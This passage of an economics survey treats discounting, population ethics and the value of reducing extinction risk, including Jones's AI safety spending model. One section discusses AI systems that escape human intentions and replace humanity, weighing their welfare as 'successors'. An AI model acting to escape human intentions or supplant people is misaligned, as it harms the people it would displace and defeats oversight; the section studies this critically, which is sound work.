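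The planner also counts two things the young leave out. The first is the harm to the old, which makes the planner stricter when the future has little weight. The second is the value of knowledge to all later generations, who could use a safe technology indefinitely if somebody first took the risk of finding out whether it was safe. For a patient planner this value outweighs the harm to the old, and every equilibrium in the last row involves less experimentation than is socially best. Giving the old an equal say reduces experimentation further, because they share the danger and get none of the benefit.

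The shortfall depends on the catastrophe being temporary. When Pitsuwan extends the model so that the damage lasts forever, the equilibrium limits for the values in the last row fall to between 21% and 28%, but the planner's limit falls to 5%. The generations then take far too much risk, because each counts only the damage within its own lifetime. So the case for more experimentation does not apply to technologies whose worst outcome is permanent.

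### Successors in the laboratory

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Oliver Hauser, David Rand, Alexander Peysakhovich and Martin Nowak tested whether people restrain themselves for successors who can never repay them. They used what they called an intergenerational goods game, in which groups of five strangers, recruited online, played one after another. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing.

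When members decided individually, groups almost always destroyed the pool. Most people took no more than their sustainable share of 10, but a minority took far more. When members instead voted, and each received the median of the five proposals, groups consistently preserved the pool. Voting failed to preserve it when the vote bound only some members. In 2018 the Social Sciences Replication Project repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and reproduced the main result of 13, including this one.

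Arithmetic explains part of the effect. Suppose two people in three would take 10 and the rest 20. Without a vote, a group of five preserves the pool only if all five hold back, which happens 13% of the time. With a median vote, only three need to hold back, which happens 79% of the time. The groups that voted did better still. Hauser and his colleagues suggest that the vote also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

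The game is better evidence about cooperation within a generation than about care for distant generations. The successors were other participants, alive at the same time and playing soon afterwards for small sums, so neither pure time preference nor kinship could affect the result. Everyone also knew exactly how much they could sustainably take from the pool. The experimenters imposed the voting rule on every group in the sequence, whereas a real generation that adopts such a rule cannot stop its successors from abolishing it.

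## How future lives are counted

A discount rate sets the weight of a future year of life relative to a present one. If a catastrophe prevents people from existing, modelers also have to decide what a year of those people's lives would have been worth, and whether it is a loss if they never exist. The running example has so far valued a year of life at one year's consumption, which is convenient but low.

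### Where welfare is zero

Economists usually write welfare as c^(1−η)/(1−η), where c is consumption. With η = 2 this is −1/c, which is negative however rich people are. The negative sign doesn't matter as long as the same people exist under every policy. If a policy doubles consumption from 1 to 2, welfare rises from −1 to −0.5, a gain of 0.5. If 10 is added to everyone's welfare, the same policy raises it from 9 to 9.5, which is still a gain of 0.5.

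The constant no longer cancels when one of the outcomes is extinction, because extinction counts as zero. Without the constant, the planner compares −1 a year with zero and chooses extinction. Adding the constant raises the value of survival to 9 a year, so the planner would give up a great deal to survive.

Choosing the constant amounts to choosing the level of consumption at which a year of life adds nothing. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, make this choice explicit by subtracting the welfare of someone who consumes a threshold amount c̄:

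u(c) = (c^(1−η) − c̄^(1−η)) / (1 − η)

Méjean and colleagues set c̄ at $2.70 a day. Dividing u(c) by u′(c)c gives the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

((c/c̄)^(η−1) − 1) / (η − 1)

With η = 2, this is 9 for people who consume ten times the threshold, 4.5 for people who consume 5.5 times the threshold, and zero for people at the threshold. It is negative for people below the threshold, such as the starving survivors in the dismal theorem.

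The value of a statistical life gives some evidence about where the zero point lies. As an illustration, if someone consumes $50,000 a year, has 40 years left and values their own life at $9 million, a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption to them. At that value, V in the running example is 300 years of consumption even with δ at 1.5%. The benefit is then three times the cost, so the planner accepts the offer. The planner also accepts it at Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slightly lower figure of four years' consumption per year of life.

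Economists can also use these estimates to express deaths as equivalent losses of consumption. Méjean and colleagues describe an early draft of Martin and Pindyck's work on deadly disasters that does this. With η = 2 and a year of life worth 4.5 years' consumption, losing 5% of the population is as bad as an 18% cut in everyone's consumption, and losing everybody is as bad as an 82% cut, which would bring the whole population down to c̄. A modeller who represents extinction as a fall in consumption therefore has to choose how far consumption falls, which amounts to choosing a zero point.

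But these estimates come from people's choices about risks to themselves. Such choices show how much better it is for them to go on living than to die, which is not obviously the same as how good it is that somebody is born.

### Five ways to add up lives

Let N be the number of people who live from now on and ū their average lifetime welfare. The main views about population size give these values to a future:

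| View | Value of a future | Effect of one more life |
|---|---|---|
| Total | N × ū | Adds the welfare in it |
| Average | ū | Improves the outcome only if the life is better than average |
| Critical-level | N × (ū − k) | Adds its welfare minus a fixed amount k |
| Number-dampened | N^γ × ū, with γ between 0 and 1 | Adds less the more people there are, if the life is an average one |
| Person-affecting | Welfare of those who exist or will exist whatever we choose | Adds nothing if the life depends on our choice |

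Each of these views has a consequence that many people reject. On the total view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The critical-level view avoids this, but it counts the world as worse when someone is born with a good life that falls below k. The average view counts the birth of a happy child as a loss if the child will be less happy than average. On the person-affecting view, hardly anybody born after the next few decades matters, because a large policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. This view therefore leaves out most distant climate damage, as well as extinction.

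Parfit's comparison of no catastrophe, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody separates the views. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that a full life is worth 1 and that a life the catastrophe cuts short is worth ½. Without a catastrophe, 800 billion people will live later. After a catastrophe that kills 99%, 760 billion will live later if the population recovers, and 8 billion if it stays at a hundredth of its former size. The table gives the share of the total loss from extinction that comes from losing the last 1%. (The figures are illustrative, with k = ½ and γ = ½.)

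| View | If the population recovers | If it stays small |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 95% | 1% |
| Average | 99% | 51% |
| Critical-level | 94% | 1% |
| Number-dampened | 97% | 6% |
| Person-affecting | 1% | 1% |

Parfit's judgement that the last step is the worst holds on four of the views if the survivors repopulate the Earth. On the average view, it holds only because the last generation dies young, which lowers the average. If that generation lived out its life and had no children, there would be no loss on this view. On the critical-level view, Parfit's judgement holds only if future lives are better than k. If k were 1.1, every future life would count as a loss, and extinction would be the best of the three outcomes.

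In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public in Britain and the United States to make a version of this comparison. Most people ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit that the step from near-extinction to extinction was the greater loss. The share rose to almost half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when survival meant a far better world than today's. Most respondents were probably thinking about the deaths when they gave the first answer. That answer looks person-affecting, but someone firmly committed to a person-affecting view would not change their answer on hearing that the distant future will be wonderful.

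Someone who holds the person-affecting view may still pay to prevent extinction. If living people have an average of 40 years left and a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, each stands to lose the equivalent of about 180 years of consumption, without discounting, and the offer in the running example is worth accepting. Someone with this view would decline the offer if a year of life were worth only one year of consumption. Nick Bostrom uses a person-affecting calculation to examine when to deploy advanced AI.

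### Climate policy that changes the chance of extinction

Méjean and colleagues put several of these views into an integrated assessment model called RESPONSE. In the model, the extinction hazard depends on the temperature T:

M = 0.1% + κ × (T − 1 °C)

Below 1 °C of warming, the hazard M stays at 0.1% a year, the value in the Stern Review. Nobody has data to estimate κ, the added hazard per degree, so Méjean and colleagues try values from zero to 1% a year. At a constant 2 °C of warming, humanity has an 89% chance of surviving a century if κ is 0.01%, and a 33% chance if κ is 1%.

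One approach sets the pure time discount rate, δ, to zero and uses the number-dampened formula, which becomes the average view at γ = 0 and the total view at γ = 1. Later people still receive less weight because they may never exist, and how much less depends on population ethics. In an illustrative calculation with a constant population and an annual extinction risk, M, of 0.1%, someone living in 1,000 years counts 41% as much as someone living in 100 years on the total view, but only 12% as much on the average view. The average view gives the later person less weight because that person exists only if humanity lasts a long time, in which case each life makes up a smaller part of the average.

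The model ranks three policies: business as usual, emissions cuts that limit warming to 3 °C, and cuts that limit it to 2 °C. The table shows which policy ranks first when the model also includes ordinary climate damage.

| Added hazard per °C | η | Average view (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | Total view (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 3 °C | 3 °C | 2 °C |
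| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 3 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| None | 3 | No cuts | No cuts | No cuts |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 | No cuts | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 3 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |

Giving more weight to population size never favours a weaker policy. The weight stops mattering once each degree of warming adds one in 10,000 to the yearly hazard, because the 2 °C policy is then best on every view. Below that level, moving even a tenth of the way from the average view to the total view can change the choice from no cuts to the strictest policy considered.

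On the total view with η = 2, and with climate damage left out, Méjean and colleagues find that the 3 °C policy is better than business as usual even if each degree of warming adds only one in ten million to the yearly extinction hazard. Under the formula from the running example, a permanent cut of one in ten million in a hazard of 0.1% is worth a tenth of a year of life, or almost a year's consumption if a year of life is worth nine years' consumption. Most of that value lies thousands of years away, so Méjean and colleagues had to run the model for 10,000 years, since a shorter horizon can wrongly favour business as usual. If each degree adds more than 50 percentage points to the yearly hazard, the planner gives up on emissions cuts because humanity is almost certain to go extinct anyway.

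The effect of η is less regular. With γ at 0.1 and an added hazard of one in a million, raising η from 2 to 3 moves the choice from 3 °C to 2 °C, although in climate models a higher η normally weakens policy. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, the published version, explain that a higher η reduces both the welfare that present people lose by consuming less and the welfare that future people gain by existing. Which falls faster depends on η itself. The next table gives the value of a future year of life in years of today's consumption, when people today consume ten times the threshold. (The figures are illustrative.)

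| η | Future people as rich as today | Future people 20 times as rich |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 |

At low values of η, much of the value of a future life comes from its wealth, and raising η shrinks that part. When η is high, anyone far above the threshold is already close to maximum welfare, so present people who give up a little consumption lose almost no welfare compared with the value of a life. The effect of η does not reverse on the average view, because extra lives are not a gain in themselves on that view.

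The model compares only three policies and does not search for the best one, so it cannot show whether a large κ would justify a policy stricter than 2 °C. It also includes extinction but no catastrophe that kills only some people.

### Aversion to an early end

A standard planner maximises the expected sum of discounted welfare, and so is neutral towards risk over that sum. If δ is zero and welfare is the same every year, this planner values an even chance of 2,000 more years or none the same as 1,000 years for certain. In *Models-as-usual for unusual risks*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015) compare a standard planner with a positive δ to one who has no pure time preference but is averse to risk over the total welfare of history. In an economy without pollution, both can produce the same interest rate. When pollution raises the chance of a collapse, the risk-averse planner chooses a much stricter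 policy. In the paper's 2013 version, switching to the risk-averse planner changes climate policy about as much as multiplying the hazard by 100.

A simplified model shows how such a large gap can arise. (It is an illustration and not taken from their paper.) Let welfare be 1 in every year, and let the risk-averse planner value a history of T years at

(1 − e^(−ρT)) / ρ

which levels off as T grows. With a constant hazard M, this planner discounts later consumption at M + ρ, exactly like a standard planner whose δ equals ρ. Survival is worth 1/(M + ρ) to both. But an extra unit of consumption today is worth only M/(M + ρ) as much to the risk-averse planner, because history will probably be long and its total is then close to the ceiling. In units of consumption, therefore, V is

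- 1/(M + ρ) for the standard planner
- 1/M for the risk-averse planner

With M at 0.1% and ρ at 1.5%, the two values are 63 years for the standard planner and 1,000 years for the risk-averse planner. In the running example, the standard planner declines the offer and the risk-averse planner accepts it, although an economist could not tell them apart by their interest rates. With M at 0.015%, the risk-averse planner's value is about 100 times the standard planner's.

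Inferring V from market returns is therefore unreliable, even when the returns reflect concern for later generations. However, risk aversion does not support every argument for caring about the far future. This planner places almost no value on lengthening a history from 1,000 years to 10,000, so a chance of an astronomically long future adds little to the case for effort.

### Whether survivors would repopulate the Earth

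Recovery matters more on the total view than on any other view in the table of Parfit's outcomes. Alexandrie and Eden accept for the sake of argument that value is proportional to the number of good lives and that most of those lives are in the far future. They then ask whether preventing extinction is still a uniquely good use of a philanthropist's money.

They assume that governments care only about current lives and already spend on each danger until the last dollar brings the same benefit against all of them. What an extra dollar does for all generations is then proportional to

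share of all present and future lives lost / share of current lives lost

Extinction kills 100% of people and prevents 100% of future lives, so the ratio of future to present losses is 100%/100%, or 1. If a catastrophe kills 10% of people and the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to zero and extinction deserves priority. If the population stays 10% smaller forever, the ratio is also 1 and extinction deserves no special priority.

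Only the Malthusian model clearly predicts recovery after a catastrophe that kills people and leaves everything else intact. If social norms set family size, the loss is permanent, so the ratio of long-run to initial population loss is 1. In Gary Becker and Robert Barro's model, survivors have more capital each and earn higher wages, so they can afford more children, but they also give up more income for the time they spend raising them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from shocks that kill less than 13%. Larger shocks cause a long-run loss larger than the initial one, and the ratio is highest for a catastrophe that kills about 35%.

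A nuclear war that killed half the population and destroyed half the capital would leave wages and wealth per person unchanged, so survivors would have no economic reason to have larger families. In a summary of the later book chapter, Alexandrie adds that none of the three models predicts recovery if the catastrophe also destroys the same share of natural resources.

The argument also applies in reverse, since saving lives and adding capital would make the population permanently larger. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that it costs $5,000 to save a life with malaria nets and $40,000 to supply one person's share of capital. At a total of $45,000 per person, $100 saves 0.0022 lives now. If humanity can expect 10²⁴ future lives and the population stays larger by the same proportion, that $100 adds 275 billion lives, more than a thousand times an estimate they cite for biosecurity spending. They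 warn against taking such figures literally.

The best reply is one they discuss themselves. Resource limits may bind again, either because evolution favours people who want large families or because AI lets the economy grow until it runs out of land or energy. A later population would then reach the same size whether or not a catastrophe had once reduced it. Such futures may also be the most populous, which gives them great weight in an expected total. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that resources eventually limit the population, but that this future contains 1,000 times as many lives as the alternative. The ratio for a catastrophe short of extinction then falls to about 0.09, even if its effect is permanent in the other 99% of cases, and preventing extinction is eleven times as valuable per current life saved. (The figures are illustrative.)

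Alexandrie and Eden answer that fertility is below replacement in many countries, so the population may shrink instead. They add that in a Malthusian world, preventing the permanent loss of farmland also has a ratio of 1. The second answer weakens the claim that extinction is unique, but it does not restore the case for preventing wars and pandemics that leave resources intact.

Their ratio also depends on governments having spread their spending evenly. If governments neglect extinction because it has never happened, the next dollar spent on preventing it may protect many more current lives than a dollar spent elsewhere. Preventing extinction would then deserve priority even at a ratio of 1.

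### AI systems as successors

Every view so far counts a future without people as empty. If AI systems replaced people, the future might not be. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include this possibility in a welfare function. In the symbols used here it is

W = ∫ e^(−δt) [U(C) + ω S(X)] dt

where C is human consumption and X is the resources that AI agents use for work that nobody has checked and that departs from what people intended. S(X) is the welfare this produces for the agents, and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight it receives. At ω = 0, AI is a tool and X is pure waste, which Catalini and colleagues call the parasite view. At ω = 1, the successor view, AI systems are humanity's descendants and X is their inheritance. Human consumption could then fall to zero without making the outcome worse, provided the AI civilisation was well enough off.

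In the running example, ω reduces the loss from an AI catastrophe. With δ at 0.1% and a year of life worth one year's consumption, the offer remains worthwhile until the successors' weighted welfare reaches 90% of what humanity would have had. With δ at 1.5% and a year of life worth 4.5 years' consumption, the limit is two-thirds. Above 100%, the planner would welcome the replacement. These calculations extend the example and do not come from Catalini and colleagues. An engineered pandemic leaves no such successors, so for anyone with a positive ω, reducing extinction risk from a pandemic is worth more than reducing it by the same amount from AI.

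The weight ω matters only if AI systems have welfare to be weighted. X measures the resources they use, and a system can consume electricity without having any experiences. If AI systems have none, their welfare S(X) is zero and the successor view gives the same answer as the parasite view. A planner has to judge whether AI systems can fare well or badly before deciding how much their welfare counts, and needs evidence for that judgment even when confident about the weight.

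The comparison with inheritance also fails for people alive at the time. Children normally inherit after their parents have lived out their lives, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the parents. On the person-affecting view, living people would still lose their 180 years of consumption whatever the value of ω, and AI systems that do not yet exist would have no more claim to exist than unborn humans.

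A planner who fully accepts ω = 1 can still reject replacement. People and AI systems might both flourish, and a future with both could be better than one with only machines. The loss should be measured against the best future that people could still bring about. X by definition arises from systems that have escaped human intentions, and there is little reason to expect such systems to happen to create as much welfare as a civilisation that had set out to do so.

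Population ethics also matters because AI systems are easy to copy. On the total view, a vast number of copies with barely positive welfare could outweigh humanity, but on a critical-level view, each copy would count as a loss if its welfare were below the critical level. Kinship in Mogensen's broad sense might extend to AI systems trained on human writing, but a planner who thinks AI systems can suffer would owe them some concern even if they were not kin.

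Catalini and colleagues hope that choosing ω will become unnecessary. If people augment their abilities enough to keep checking what AI systems do, X stays small and its weight hardly matters. They also suggest that augmented humans and advanced AI systems would come to agree about the facts, since both study the same universe, but they concede that agreeing about physics does not guarantee shared goals.

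## How much to spend on reducing the risk from advanced AI

A danger that may arrive within ten or twenty years threatens people already alive, so the case for acting against it may not depend on the weight given to future generations. Jones tests this idea for advanced AI. He assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his baseline, he gives future generations no weight.

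He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people stayed at home in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think that AI is at least as dangerous. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

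### Jones's calculation

The decision problem is the effort rule for a one-time danger. People give up a share s of their income every year until the danger arrives, and the risk falls with what they spend:

p = (1 − f) p₀ + f p₀ e^(−αs)

Here p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, f is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets α from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on safety.

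| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, p₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that money can remove, f | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 2 | fixed |
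| Yearly discounting | 1% | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 180 is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, and it applies to an American of about 40 with 40 years left to live. The danger arrives ten years later, when this person has 30 years left, which lowers the value to 135. Discounting for the ten-year wait lowers it further, to 122.

If one year's GDP halves the removable risk, ten years of spending at a share s leave a fraction 0.5^(10s) of it, or e^(−6.93s). The first unit of spending therefore lowers the risk at a rate of 6.93 × 0.5 × 1%, and multiplying this by 122 gives 4.23. The effort rule becomes

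e^(6.93s) = 4.23 (1 − s)²

The two sides are equal at s = 15.8%, and spending at that level lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% / 2% | 8.3% / 23.2% |
| Money can remove 20% / 80% of the risk | 5.9% / 20.8% |
| One year's GDP eliminates 20% / 80% of the removable risk | 7.2% / 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million / $15 million | 8.3% / 20.2% |
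| Danger arrives in 5 / 20 years | 16.9% / 10.2% |
| Modest weight on future generations | 29.5% |

Better technology for reducing risk can lower the amount people should spend. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, they should spend less than the baseline, because a smaller sum would remove most of that risk. They should also spend less than the baseline if a year's GDP would eliminate only 20%, because the money would reduce the risk too little.

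Jones then solves the problem 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges above.

| | No weight on future generations | Modest weight | No weight, risk of 0 to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean spending | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs with no spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

These figures all come from the March 2025 working paper. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), also concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. An article by Gilson (2026) from Jones's business school at Stanford still reports mean spending of slightly more than 8%, with no spending in about a third of the runs.

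### A cost counted once instead of ten times

These results seem too large for the value of life behind them. Giving up 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs each person about $88,000. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $23,000 after allowing for the wait. Even removing the entire removable half of the risk would be worth only $34,000. (This check and the corrected figures below are not in Jones's paper.)

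The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The equation measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year's. Counting the full cost divides the 4.23 by ten. The right side is then below 1 even at s = 0, so the best level of spending is zero.

| Risk without spending | Best spending, Jones's equation | Best spending, all ten years counted |
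|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

When all ten years are counted, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. In the selfish simulations, spending would then be zero in roughly five of every six runs, instead of one in three. Jones's rougher estimate avoids this mistake. It spreads a willingness to pay of $100,000 over two decades, which comes to about 5% of GDP a year, but that is the most people would pay to remove the danger completely.

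The equation still shows how the answer changes with each assumption. Its baseline is also exactly right for a 10% risk with the full cost counted, because the larger risk and the larger cost cancel out. The calculations below by discount rate and age apply to that case as well as to Jones's.

### Ten years of discounting

Jones discounts by 1% a year over the ten-year wait. The next table shows solutions to his equation at other rates, calculated in two ways. In the middle column, a life is worth 180 years' consumption at every discount rate. In the last column, a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption, and people also discount the 30 years they would have left after the danger.

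| Yearly discount rate | Spending, value of a life fixed | Spending, value of a year of life fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| 2% | 14.7% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 11.4% | 4.0% |

With the value of a life fixed, raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% cuts spending on AI safety by little more than a quarter. In DICE, the same change cut the social cost of carbon to a fifteenth of its original value. The main reason for the difference is that the benefits of AI safety spending come sooner. At 5% a year, a benefit keeps 60% of its value after ten years and 0.6% after a hundred. People would spend nothing on AI safety only if the discount rate exceeded 14%.

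The middle column is closer to how governments value lives. The $10 million already reflects people's impatience about their own later years. If people were more impatient than economists thought, each year of their lives would have to be worth more to them for the total to still be $10 million. The last column leaves out this adjustment, so it probably overstates the effect of impatience.

Diminishing returns also make spending less sensitive to time preference, and to the value of the future generally. Suppose a planner counts every future life, expects the population to be constant and safe once the danger has passed, and values a year of life at 4.5 years' consumption. Jones's equation then has the planner spending 24% of GDP when δ is 1.5% and 52% when δ is 0.1%. The value at stake is 17 times as large in the second case, but spending only about doubles, because each further halving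 of the removable risk costs as much as the last and saves half as many lives.

### Age and care for the young

A single discount rate leaves out larger differences between people of different ages. A 70-year-old may not live long enough to face the danger. If the value of a life is proportional to the years left in it, Jones's equation gives the following levels of spending for people who care only about themselves.

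| Age | Years left | Years left when the danger arrives | Preferred spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 21% |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 16% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 11% |
| 70 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Anyone with fewer than about 17 years left to live would vote against any spending. The proportional rule is crude, since the amount people will pay for safety doesn't fall steadily with age. But some conflict between young and old seems hard to avoid when both pay the same share of income.

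A little altruism removes most of the gap between what older and younger people would spend. If a 70-year-old gives half weight to the life of one 20-year-old, she has 30 years at stake: 5 of her own and 25 from the young person's 50. The 40-year-old also has 30 years at stake, so both would choose to spend 15.8%. A weight of about 4% is enough for the 70-year-old to support some spending. Care for a grandchild who is already alive can therefore motivate spending on AI risk, much as care for the unborn motivates spending on longer-term dangers such as climate change.

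Jones's own version of altruism adds as many future people as are alive today. He values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since they have their whole lives ahead of them. He says this triples the stake, which would give 27.4%, but the 29.5% he reports corresponds to multiplying it by 3.67. The reported figure is consistent with adding twice the full 180 years to the 135 that living people would still have.

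Such altruism matters more when people count all ten years of the cost. With a risk of 1%, they would spend nothing for their own sake, but they would spend 2.7% of GDP if the stake were three times as large. The claim that self-interest is enough therefore holds only if the danger is larger, or cheaper to reduce, than Jones assumes.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion similar to Jones's without an optimising model. They ask whether a list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would pass the test that American agencies already apply to road safety or pollution.

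Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates from Ord's *The Precipice* and an interview with him. Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which together imply at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, or five in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

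They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year, as if all the lives were saved at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion. About four-fifths of that benefit goes to Americans already alive, and their share alone exceeds the cost. If the measures instead lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

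On the cautious figures, the measures still pass a cost-benefit test at any discount rate up to about 12%. The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is less secure. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The measures fail the cautious test if the true reduction is below 0.06 percentage points, and no experiment or record of past catastrophes could settle whether it is.

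The itemised costs total about $320 billion, mostly for biosecurity, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The calculation supports funding the whole list, but it does not show that spending anything like 1% of GDP a year on AI safety alone is justified.

### What longtermism would add

Longtermists hold that people should be particularly concerned with making humanity's distant future go well. Many argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many people would never live. Shulman and Thornley think this argument should not guide a democratic government, because it implies that almost any sacrifice is worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government acting on it might build isolated underground colonies, pay researchers to abandon their fields, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this, and it would soon lose the support of its voters.

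They also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best measures for preventing extinction are mostly also good ways of saving people alive today, so a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would pay for them, as a longtermist policy would. Once those measures were in place, further ones would reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation. Safer research halves the first chance, and early detection halves the second. Either measure alone lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but adding the other lowers it only from 0.5% to 0.25%.

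Jones's equation provides a test of this claim. With a 10% danger and the full cost counted, self-interested people would remove about two-thirds of the removable risk. A planner who counts all future lives with a δ of 0.1% would remove 97%, at more than three times the cost. Ordinary analysis would then achieve most of what a longtermist wants. With a 1% danger, however, self-interested people would do nothing, while the longtermist planner would spend 29% of GDP to remove 87% of the removable risk. Under Shulman and Thornley's compromise, longtermists therefore give up little only if the selfish case for action is already strong.

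A refuge that shelters a few thousand people through a catastrophe might let civilisation recover, which would benefit the distant future, but it would save almost none of the people who paid for it. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges out of what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, which American courts and agencies have sometimes taken into account for wilderness and disabled access. If each American gave $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. They also urge longtermists to publicly commit to asking governments for no more than citizens are willing to pay, because other citizens might otherwise shut them out of policy altogether.

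A longtermist can reply that voters' support limits what a government can do but does not show what it should do. Unborn people cannot vote, and a rule that counts them only as far as living people care about them gives them no independent claim. This reply has force as moral philosophy, but it does not show that any government could sustain the stronger policy. Longtermists who want results therefore have reason to accept the compromise until they can persuade more people.

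### How large is the danger?

Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of control. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was asked, and the means were above 10%. These estimates can't be used directly in the equation because they include outcomes other than extinction and cover much more than ten years. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century would be about 1% per decade, which is Jones's baseline.

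Other forecasters are less worried. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records and 3% among specialists. Spread over the decades, the lower figure is well below the 0.24% threshold for spending in Jones's equation. Both the survey and the tournament predate much of the recent progress in AI.

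The economist Danial Lashkari discussed Jones's paper at a 2025 meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research. His slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, list several reasons why surveys of this kind may mislead. People handle small probabilities badly, vivid dangers come to mind too easily, and the framing of a question affects the answer. He also quotes critics who complain that the organisers approached the subject from the standpoint of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley likewise mention that answers in an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers varied implausibly with small changes in wording.

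Lashkari asks whether a planner without reliable probabilities should prepare for the worst of those that seem possible. If the danger could be anywhere from 0 to 2%, the planner would act as though it were 2%, and spending under Jones's equation would rise to 23.2%. But if safety spending might also do nothing, the worst case is a 2% danger that no amount of money can reduce, and the planner would spend nothing. Preparing for the worst is therefore not a clear guide to spending when both the danger and the effect of spending are uncertain.

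### What the money buys

Nobody has measured how much each dollar spent on AI safety reduces the risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk, which implies that the first billion dollars would lower the chance of extinction by about one in 9 million. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply a reduction more than 20 times as large per dollar, averaged over the three dangers they consider.

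The disagreement matters most for small budgets. If we count only the 340 million Americans alive today and value their lives as Jones does, a billion dollars is well spent when it lowers the risk by about one in 2.3 million. That seems a modest requirement for a field with little money. Jones's result that spending should be zero for a 1% danger depends on his choice of a smooth curve, in which the first dollars reduce risk no more effectively than the effect of spending a year's GDP would suggest. The result is therefore weak evidence against spending a few billion dollars, although it does count against spending 16% of GDP.

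Money may also be the wrong measure of effort. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the danger would slow the development of AI. Their main drawback would then be that people receive some of AI's benefits later or not at all, which a budget for safety research leaves out. He adds that some AI catastrophes, such as mass unemployment or a dangerous concentration of power, might kill nobody, and the value of a statistical life does not measure those losses.

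### Who would pay

Jones writes as if one decision-maker could decide for all of society. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a comment on his paper, the economist Judith Chevalier asks who would do the spending. A country that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

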